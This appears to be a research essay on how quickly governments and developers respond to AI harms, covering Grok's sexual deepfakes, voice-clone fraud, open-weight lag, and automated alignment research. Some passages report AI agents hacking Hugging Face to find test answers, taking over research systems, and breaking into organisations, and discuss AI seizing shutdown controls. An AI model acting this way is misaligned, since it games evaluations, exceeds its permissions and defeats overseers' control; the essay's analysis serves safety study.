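| 6 February | Creating such images becomes a crime in Britain | 39 |
| 7 May | EU lawmakers agree on a ban | 129 |
| 14 October | Ofcom still has no provisional decision | 289 |
| 2 December | The EU ban starts to apply | 338 |

Newswav gives the dates for the feature and its restrictions, and Ofcom (2026) those for the investigations.

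Detection was easy because Grok posted the images in public. The research group AI Forensics had collected 50,000 posts by 1 January, and Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images in them showed people in minimal clothing. The company could have switched the feature off that day. Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so switching the feature off on 5 January, when Ofcom contacted the company, would have prevented about a million of them by 9 January. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the longer delay here, since OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within five days of starting the release.

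The restrictions were also incomplete. X said it would block images of real people in underwear or bikinis only where such images are illegal, according to Newswav, so the reach of the fix depended on existing law. Taylor Wessing (2026) mentions reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear images of real people on the morning after the change. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X that day. Reuters later found Grok still making sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

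xAI also didn't need new research to prevent the episode, since other developers' image tools had been refusing such requests for years. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that the safeguards were missing by choice. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The article is an opinion piece, and some of its evidence comes from undecided lawsuits. Still, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why X left Grok out of its reports.

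Regulators started quickly but were slow to finish. Ofcom contacted X within a week, over the New Year holiday, but it must give a company a chance to respond before each decision. It also found that the law didn't let it investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because Parliament had written the rules mainly for services where users share material with each other. Ofcom had nevertheless persuaded the company to restrict the app by October. The European Commission's investigation was also still open on 3 December, 311 days after it began.

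### The first day of the EU ban

The EU moved faster on the new ban than on the old rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. After the Grok episode, lawmakers added the ban to that bill, and the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced the deal on 7 May. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments came into force in July. Companies then had until 2 December to comply.

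The EU ban covers AI systems built to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general tools that could foreseeably make such images and lack adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that on the ban's first day people in Germany and Italy could still reach nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" sites, which had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid using a real person's photo, the testers uploaded a realistic AI-made one to ten sites. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. Most sites seemed to rely on a box that users tick to say they have consent.

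Testing the sites on the first day was harsh, and the photo showed nobody identifiable, so the results don't prove that the sites broke the law. They do show how little had changed in the months companies had to prepare. At least two sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The adaptation buffer, the time before a capability becomes widely available, is therefore over for this kind of image. Authorities can still pressure the companies that the sites depend on. The Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta on the same day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, and Mantzarlis found that the sites were still using Cloudflare and Google.

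### Cloned voices and fake advertisements

Criminals were using cloned voices by 2019. That March, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a phone call in what he thought was his German boss's voice. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake.

The simplest defense against a phone call that uses a cloned voice is to hang up and call the person back on a number already known to be theirs. The fraudster usually doesn't control the real person's phone, so the check works however good the imitation is, whereas a voice detector needs updating for every new generator. Companies were already using this check against forged emails and invoices before voice cloning was common. It can fail if, for instance, a criminal has taken over the real person's phone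 number.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest a related rule to counter email fraud. Only a few employees would have access to sensitive information, and they would need a colleague's approval to use it. A company could apply the same rule to large payments. A simpler check worked for a Ferrari executive in July 2024. He asked a caller who sounded like his chief executive which book the chief executive had just recommended, and the caller hung up.

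These are individual cases, and the weakness of calling back is that people have to do it while someone they believe is their boss or their frightened child is urging them to hurry. A firm can require a call-back for large payments so that nobody has to offend a superior by asking for one, but families have to rely on habit. Research would be useful if it measured which training or bank procedures lead people to call back, while knowing more about how the voices are made would add little.

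Calling back doesn't protect people who respond to a fake advertisement, because they have no known number to call. In December 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, including AI-made videos of famous people recommending investments. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the proceedings began in April 2024 and that the risk had barely changed across Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta rejects the findings and says it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements since last year, 92% of them before anyone complained, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. Among other things, the Commission wants Meta to check who is behind its advertisements. This would take hardly any research,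 but Meta would need staff to do it and would lose some paying customers.

### What more research could have shortened

Earlier research shortened the design stage in several of these cases. Image matching was ready when Congress wrote the 48-hour rule, and the C2PA standard existed before image generators became popular in 2022, but neither came into general use quickly. Camera makers gain little from attaching C2PA records that websites delete, and websites gain little from displaying records that few pictures have. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* also attributes the delay to the number of companies that must agree on an open standard, and defends it as necessary for wide adoption.

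Research can sometimes get around such an obstacle. For example, a watermark in a picture can point to a stored copy of the picture's record, so the record survives even when a website deletes the attached data. Earlier work on such watermarks might have saved some of the years since 2021. For sexual deepfakes, it is hard to name a discovery that would have sped up the response much. Before Grok's feature appeared, developers could already have built models that reject requests to undress people, and governments could already have banned making the images and given a regulator power over chatbots.

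The evidence is mixed on whether advance research speeds up the law by giving legislators evidence and a draft to work from. In the United States, Congress had draft bills by 2018 and good figures by 2019, but didn't pass a law until 2025. Britain offers better support. Parliament had passed the offence of creating fake intimate images in June 2025, as part of a law on data, but ministers hadn't brought it into force. During the Grok scandal they said they would, and it applied 39 days after Grok's image feature appeared. This would have taken far longer if Parliament had started drafting in January. But the offence had been ready for almost eight months by the time it applied, and ministers could have brought it into force before the feature appeared.

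The EU is somewhere in between. Its lawmakers had a bill in progress and an existing law with a list of forbidden practices, fines and enforcers, but no finished ban. They reached agreement 129 days after the Grok episode began, which is quick for the EU. In both places a scandal created urgency and earlier work sped up the response. That work was mostly legal drafting, which counts as preparation more than research.

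Having rules ready did much less to speed up enforcement, as the open cases against X and Meta show. Some of the delay might be avoidable. When the EU ban began, the Commission's guidelines on how to apply it were still a draft, open for comments until 8 January 2027. Investigators also lack a lawful way to test whether a site will digitally undress a real person without consent. Mantzarlis suggests a legal exemption for tests that use real photos people have donated for the purpose. Regulators could collect such photos and agree on a test before the next tool appears.

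## How much warning there is, and when a response comes too late

A response is fast enough if it is finished before attackers are ready. Suppose researchers show that a new AI model can break into a hospital's systems, and the hospital needs 100 days to repair them. If criminals get a similar model after 120 days, the hospital finishes with 20 days to spare. If they get one after 60 days, they have 40 days to attack before the repairs are done. More generally, if the defenders' work takes W days and attackers get the ability after B days, the danger lasts W − B days, or zero days if W is smaller than B. Research that shortens W removes a day of danger for each day it saves, until W equals B.

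### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before attackers catch up. This buffer exists because the first model with a dangerous ability is expensive to train, so only a few companies have one. The cost of matching that model then falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts the delay at a year or less for general performance on consumer graphics chips.

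Toner concludes that governments can't keep a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals for long without increasingly intrusive controls. She would rather they used the buffer, the time before criminals get that ability, to prepare. She suggests, for example, helping utilities rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, though she says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

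Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of an ability. In Toner's account, the buffer starts once people can clearly see the danger coming, so researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the ability sooner. In April 2025 she thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Most measurements start later, when a closed model first shows an ability, and stop when an open-weight model matches it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to actually score higher. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

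Open-weight models may be further behind the best models than Epoch AI's four months. Companies don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest, which would make it nearly eight months. It also warns that open-weight models may look worse than they are on private tests because outside companies run the models.

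*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) directly measures the lag in hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the simulated attacks less because it has only a few of them, and the networks had no defenders. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different measure and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so the lag may have stopped shrinking.

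A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because the leading models improve quickly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed US models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it couldn't complete the hardest levels. Other tests show a smaller difference. In one, described in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in simulated break-ins, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. The DeepSeek model fell further behind in the harder of the two scenarios, so the buffer probably lasts longest for the most difficult attacks.

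### Comparing the buffer with response times

Four months is about 120 days, and seven months is about 210. The response times in the table come from vaccines, software, AI models and law.

| Response | Time taken | Against a 4-month buffer | Against a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o | 5 days | 115 days to spare | 205 days to spare |
| Fully patching one flaw that attackers use (median) | 43 days | 77 days to spare | 167 days to spare |
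| A vaccine under the 100 Days Mission (a target) | 100 days | 20 days to spare | 110 days to spare |
| First authorised COVID-19 vaccine | 326 days | 206 days late | 116 days late |
| Patching a flaw in healthcare (average) | 491 days | 371 days late | 281 days late |
| One COVID-19 vaccine dose for 70% of US adults | Over 551 days | Over 431 days late | Over 341 days late |
| US federal law on sexual deepfakes | About 7½ years | About 7 years late | About 7 years late |

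So the buffer is long enough to replace a model or install an urgent patch, but too short to develop a vaccine, update a typical hospital's systems or pass a law. This conclusion doesn't depend much on which measurement is right. Every response that the table shows as late would still be late with a lag of ten months, the longest AISI found in 2025.

The comparison makes vaccines look faster than they would be, because developers can't start on one until they know the pathogen. They wouldn't know which virus to expect just from hearing that AI will soon help people make dangerous ones. During the buffer they can only do advance work, such as testing prototype vaccines, reserving factories and stockpiling respirators, and the 326 days would begin after the attack. Software defenders are better off because they can use the new model to look for the flaws that attackers will later find.

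But the 43-day figure is for a single flaw, and a capable model finds thousands. Seven months after defenders got early access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported.

Large companies probably made better use of the time. According to a social media post reproduced by Mediafax, a paper compared 13 US companies that had early access with 267 Chinese technology firms that didn't. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than that comparison would predict, but only about 40% more than a comparison with 26 large firms outside China would predict. Anthropic had picked the 13 companies, so early access may explain only part of the difference.

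Governments gave a warning before the buffer ended. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a June call to action from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That month, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn newly published patches into working attacks within hours. By 29 October, less than five months later, Epoch AI had reported similar results for GLM-5.3, which anyone can download.

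Late October also brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, which he reads as the system working. The flaws included php2shell, which affected software behind a large share of the world's websites. But the security company Hacktron's *php2shell* found no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks by 26 October. It suggests that criminals find it hard to make money from most break-ins. It also found that open-weight models failed to adapt a working attack to a new target, though two closed models did so within hours. This was one company's test on one target, but it illustrates that attackers face delays too. The danger may therefore start to grow when the buffer ends, rather than bring disaster right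 away.

### Whether people use the time they have

A long warning helps only if people act on it. In 2020 several AI safety researchers debated whether the response to COVID-19 showed how the world would handle dangerous AI. They were mainly discussing a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over years instead of suddenly.

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna wrote that a slow takeoff should let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that they have a serious problem. The pandemic had offered the same opportunities, and most institutions had wasted them. Governments had experience of SARS but didn't adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. While the virus was spreading in China, Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing,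 and most did neither. As late as March 2020, many people were still calling the virus "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before most people agreed, and risk seeming to panic. Krakovna expected the same to happen with AI.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, disagreed about how much people could learn about AI from the response to COVID-19. Institutions had taken about two months to act, which was too slow for a pandemic, but he thought a slow AI takeoff would give them years. He also thought that COVID-19 had brought many new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the causes of misalignment would change little as AI systems grew more powerful, even if the effects became much worse. He hoped that people would learn from the failures of weak systems and prevent failures in powerful ones. He would be pessimistic too if the plan were to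 notice a powerful system failing and then mobilise.

Raymond Arnold was very surprised that anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI, which has no precedent, than from a pandemic. He also doubted that new problems explained the failures of 2020, since some countries had coped well with the same information. Shah agreed that novelty didn't excuse governments, because they had failed at problems they already understood. But he kept his other two arguments, and said he had meant that few new *causes* of misalignment would appear in the last couple of years before a catastrophe.

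I think the argument about time is the most important one, and Krakovna answered it well. She accepted that the scramble to respond to the pandemic in 2020 was a better guide to AI that develops over months. For a slow takeoff, she pointed to the years before 2020, when experts kept warning of a pandemic and most governments still didn't stock up on supplies. More time doesn't help much if people don't use it to prepare.

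The events of 2026 partly support both Shah and Krakovna. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for answers to a test. In the 2020 exchange, Shah had mentioned a game-playing AI that steered its boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Both systems were trying to get a high score, so the attack was a new effect of a known cause, which fits Shah's claim. However, knowing about the cause didn't prevent the attack, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after an alert two weeks earlier, much as Krakovna would have predicted.

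Shah's hope for prevention is harder to judge. OpenAI used the attack to build a test for its next model, but another research model gained internet access in September. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that people have months to prepare for misuse. Shah's estimate of years was about misalignment, so this doesn't show that he was wrong.

Practice may speed up responses. According to a later comment on Krakovna's post, governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although some banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home.

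### Fleming's warning about antibiotics

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people might one day buy the drug in shops, take too little of it, and so make their bacteria resistant. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, estimates that resistance became an urgent and widespread problem in the late 1960s. By then, more than 80% of infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium, were resistant to penicillin, and researchers were finding new antibiotics more slowly. If so, the world had at least 20 years' notice. Hospitals had much less, because most of their *Staphylococcus* infections were resistant within a few years of the lecture.

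Politicians acted quickly at first. The British government consulted Fleming and three other scientists, and in 1947 Parliament passed a law controlling the sale of penicillin. By 1953 the FDA had made antibiotics available only by prescription in the United States, partly because of resistance.

In 1949 scientists discovered by accident that antibiotics make livestock grow faster. The United States licensed animal feed containing antibiotics in 1951. The British Parliament allowed it in 1953, although members knew about antibiotic resistance and one asked "whether we have all gone mad". Sixteen years later, in 1969, a government report said that the feed was contributing to resistance and recommended a partial ban.

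Two decades of warning led to some early laws but hardly any early research. In the 1940s the bacteriologist Mary Barber tested what happened when a hospital restricted its use of antibiotics, but few people noticed her work. Stewart found no study from before 1957 of how common resistant strains were outside hospitals. Interest in resistance fell in the 1950s because companies kept discovering new antibiotics, and it rose sharply only when those discoveries slowed.

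Stewart thinks that policymakers still avoided the worst outcome for several decades, because resistance spread slowly enough for them to correct mistakes. He chose the case for its resemblance to AI risk, so it isn't evidence of how often people waste a long warning. But conditions were unusually favourable for acting on the warning. Scientists had produced resistance in the laboratory by 1942, the experts the British government consulted were unanimous, and the man giving the warning was a celebrity.

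### Harms that no response can undo

Some harms quickly become permanent, so a faster response helps only if it comes before then. Suppose an attack does permanent damage after ten days. Cutting the response time from 300 days to 100 would prevent none of the damage, while cutting it from 12 days to nine would prevent all of it. If the damage were complete within an hour, even a one-day response would be too late.

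Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense that nobody can then ban people from using a downloaded copy. By contrast, Anthropic could ban accounts that used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Other harms disable the people or systems that would respond. A cyberattack could cut off the electricity that engineers need to repair the damage, and a severe pandemic could make vaccine workers too ill to work. An AI system could take over the computers that its developer would use to shut it down. OpenAI's agents did something like this on a small scale in July 2026, when they took over some of the company's research systems. A slow start then slows the rest of the response, and past some point nobody can respond.

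Toner excludes loss of control over AI from her argument about buffers. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

For harms like these, advance research is useful mainly if it prevents the first case. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%. Research that halves the yearly risk reduces this to just under 10%, even if it doesn't speed up the response. The safeguard also has to work the first time. The formula (d + t)/p applies when a team whose candidate fails can try another, but here only the first candidate's chance of success counts. Researchers can raise that chance by testing safeguards on weaker systems. This helps only if the results carry over to stronger ones, so it matters a great deal whether Shah is right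 that the causes of misalignment will stay much the same.

### Whether there will be a clear warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt development of the most advanced AI, doubt that a useful warning will come. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that the damage AI does won't grow in proportion to its capability. Systems weak enough to be safe may never do anything clearly alarming, and a superintelligent one would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that serves as a warning would therefore probably come from a much weaker AI, and people could draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might say they needed to build better AI for defence.

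They also doubt that AI companies could learn enough from an accident. They say that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without knowing exactly what went wrong. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could trace the probable cause of the fatal Apollo 1 fire because they understood the spacecraft's parts. If the doubt is justified, research into why models behave as they do would make later warnings more useful, even if it prevented nothing by itself.

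Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in August 2025 that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". They were wrong about that, since the attack on Hugging Face was news around the world, and OpenAI paused some of its training. But OpenAI's main changes were better isolation and monitoring, and it restarted its largest training run after 39 days. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that people would respond to a mishap with today's AI by fixing that problem and carrying on.

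On this view, a shock gives an opening to whoever has a plan ready, so warnings aren't necessarily useless. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Similarly, Britain's Parliament had already passed a law making it an offence to create fake intimate images when the Grok scandal began.

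Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful that society can adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that a new AI ability takes a long time to change the economy because companies first have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. This delay gives people time to see the effects on jobs and respond.

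Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this argument to misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. For misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their main precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone could use these tools, and defenders made them part of their routine. They admit that the early internet is a less reassuring precedent, because 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

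Slow adoption can also hurt defenders. A hospital has to approve, buy and test an AI security tool before it helps anyone, while a criminal can download a model and start the same day. So the delays that give workers time to adjust to AI may leave hospitals and schools unprotected for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting access to AI gains a few months at most, which is close to the measured lags, and they want governments to use that time to build resilience. They acknowledge that this requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. The recent federal effort they mention on cyber risks is a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination.

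## Whether to do the research now or later

If people will have only months between a warning and an attack, they have a good reason to start the research now. But researchers who start early have to guess what the threat will look like, and a wrong guess can waste most of their work. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord set out reasons for starting early and for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He was writing about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, but most of his reasoning also applies to smaller harms.

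### Ord's argument

People see distant threats poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Suppose a researcher spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If she had waited, she could have chosen a better project and used better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

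Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction, ideally before its money is spent. Another is self-improvement, such as training, because someone who learns a skill early has more years to use it. Early work can also increase the money and labour available later. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work.

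Ord saw serial depth as a reason to start some of the specific research early too. If a project has ten steps that each take a year and depend on the one before, no number of extra scientists can finish it in two years. He was less certain about serial depth than about anything else in the essay, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years would usually be enough.

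The coronavirus research suggests that it can take longer. McLellan and his colleagues took about nine years to develop the stabilised spike protein, and much of that work had to be done in order. A hurried team with more money might have been much faster, though.

Ord concluded that people should first build up money, skills and influence, which they can later direct at whatever turns out to matter, and leave most specific research until the threat is closer. He made some exceptions for early research that can show whether a risk is real, make the subject respectable among academics, or give a new movement something concrete to gather around.

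### If the threat is closer than Ord assumed

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate of when there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median among leading AI researchers was 2050. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years can accept the rest of Ord's reasoning and still reach a different conclusion.

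Suppose that research done 30 years early is worth a tenth as much as research done at the right time, and that its value falls by the same percentage with each extra year. Each year then reduces its value by about 7%, so research done five years early keeps about 68% of its value. Investing the money to fund research later is also less attractive when the wait is shorter, because at 3% a year money grows by 143% in 30 years but by only 16% in five. And a project with six consecutive steps that each take a year will finish too late if it starts only five years ahead.

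The value of early AI research may fall much faster than this. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study of AI health advice that tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

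Results about a particular model go out of date quickly, but the method often doesn't, because other researchers can ask newer models the same questions. The sycophancy tests that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 would still have been useful in 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### When people learn about a harm only by using the technology

Ord assumed that people would understand a threat better as it came closer. In the economist Joshua Gans's model, from *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024, revised January 2025), people learn nothing by waiting unless they use the technology.

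Gans imagines two competing technologies, A and B, which could be two ways of building AI. Each suits some industries better than others. Each may also, with a probability μ of at most one half, cause a harm that nobody knows about at first. In each of two periods, a fixed pool of scientists divides its effort between A and B. If the work on a technology succeeds, its quality rises by one step, Δ. Industries then choose a technology and may discover the harm, δ, by using it.

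Suppose each advance adds 10 to a technology's value and its harm subtracts 12. After one advance, a harmful technology is worth −2, so people should stop using it. After a second advance, it is worth 8, so people should use it despite the harm. This reversal is possible because Gans assumes that the harm (δ) is between the value of one advance (Δ) and the value of two (2Δ).

If no harm appears, people become more confident that the technology is safe. When a share I of industries has used it without trouble, the chance that it is harmful falls to

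μ(1 − I) / (μ(1 − I) + 1 − μ).

If μ is one in three, the chance stays at one in three when nobody has used it and falls to one in five when half of the industries have.

Suppose that only A advances in the first period, every industry uses it, and it turns out to be harmful. Nobody knows whether B is safe. One more success would make A worth 20 minus a harm of 12, or 8. A first success would make B worth 10 minus an expected harm of 4, or 6. A government that wanted the best result for society would therefore put more than half of the scientists on A, even though it knows A is harmful. Gans calls this doubling down, and it is the better choice when μ is greater than (δ − Δ)/δ.

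| Harm | Chance that B is harmful | A after another advance | B after its first advance | Where most scientists should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 8 | 8.8 | B |
| 12 | 1 in 3 | 8 | 6 | A |
| 18 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 4 | B |

Spreading research across both technologies helps if both advance in the first period. Suppose half of the industries use each one, A proves harmful and B causes no trouble. B is already worth 10 − 2.4 = 7.6, and another advance would make it worth 17.6. Without the earlier progress, it could reach only 6. At the start, when neither technology is ahead, Gans's planner divides the scientists equally.

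These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A technology can advance only one step per period, however many scientists work on it (a simple form of serial depth), so B can't catch up quickly after A's harm appears. In the basic model, further research makes a technology more useful without making the harm larger, so enough progress can outweigh the harm. If the harm were greater than 20, two advances wouldn't be enough. People can also stop using a technology without penalty, which they couldn't do after a permanent catastrophe.

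Gans modelled technologies that can substitute for each other. Neither technology protects anyone from the other, and no scientist in the model can reduce a harm or discover it in a laboratory, which is most of what defensive researchers try to do. His reasoning about alternatives still applies to AI. A developer that may have to abandon one way of training AI benefits from having a second, but only if somebody has developed it far enough beforehand and it is unlikely to have the same fault. His reasoning about doubling down applies less well, because although a company can sometimes justify a flawed system by making it more useful, no amount of usefulness would justify a serious risk of catastrophe.

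### Leaving the research to AI

People might also wait because AI could soon do the research more quickly and cheaply. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents could correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, made-up facts and giving in to jailbreaks.

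Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A program then scored the model on three to five standard tests, and the agent used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's other abilities.

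The agents improved all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For every behaviour, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each person up to eight hours. They proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

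On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the proposals of six human researchers closed 20% on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, which might have been partly lucky, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored. The result is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers.

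In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap on the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. But that training has to cover far more than ten behaviours, so the result doesn't mean that 60 hours of automated work could replace it.

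Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and they measured only a few of the abilities that a method might damage. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

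The agents also relied on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a version of one published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the share of the gap that the agents closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. The underlying model would also have learned about much of this research during training, even without the review. Giving agents a specific idea from one of the human researchers didn't help, so the agents seem to benefit more from a body of published work than from advice on where to start.

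### How much a head start would still save

If AI makes research faster, research done in advance saves less time. In the earlier example of a 660-day response, understanding took 300 days. If AI does that work ten times faster, it takes 30 days and the total falls to 390. Having the knowledge beforehand would then save 30 days instead of 300. Testing and production would make up 90% of the response, up from 53%, as Amdahl's law predicts.

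A model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a similar result for a different decision, how long to delay launching an AI system far more capable than people while safety research continues. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and research halves it each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If earlier work had already lowered the risk to 5%, the best delay would be 6.8 months, so the earlier work saves about two years. If research instead cuts the risk by 99% a year, the same early work shortens the best delay from 9.5 months to 5.9, saving less than four months. These delays are best for the narrow goal of giving people alive today the longest expected lives, and the model leaves out future generations.

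Tests can remain slow even when other parts of research speed up. Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes 75 hours, or 15 hours if five agents share the work. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took three days to test, five agents would need 90 days to test 150 attempts. The agents would then gain a lot from knowing beforehand which methods were likely to work, or from having a short test that predicted the result of the long one.

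### Checking research done by AI

The agents succeeded on problems for which people had already built good tests. The agents had several benchmarks for each behaviour, and when Chen and colleagues gave them only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Someone who wants to leave research to AI therefore needs several good tests first, which is a reason to do some work in advance.

Developers don't always know what to test for. After its models broke into three organisations, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution. Without such tests, automated researchers would have had no score to improve before the incidents.

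Bowkis, who works at AISI, and his colleagues think this problem will get worse. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), they argue that AI could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a new model is safe, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Much of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as whether good behaviour in a test means that a model will behave well when it has real power. If people train AI to produce research that they approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

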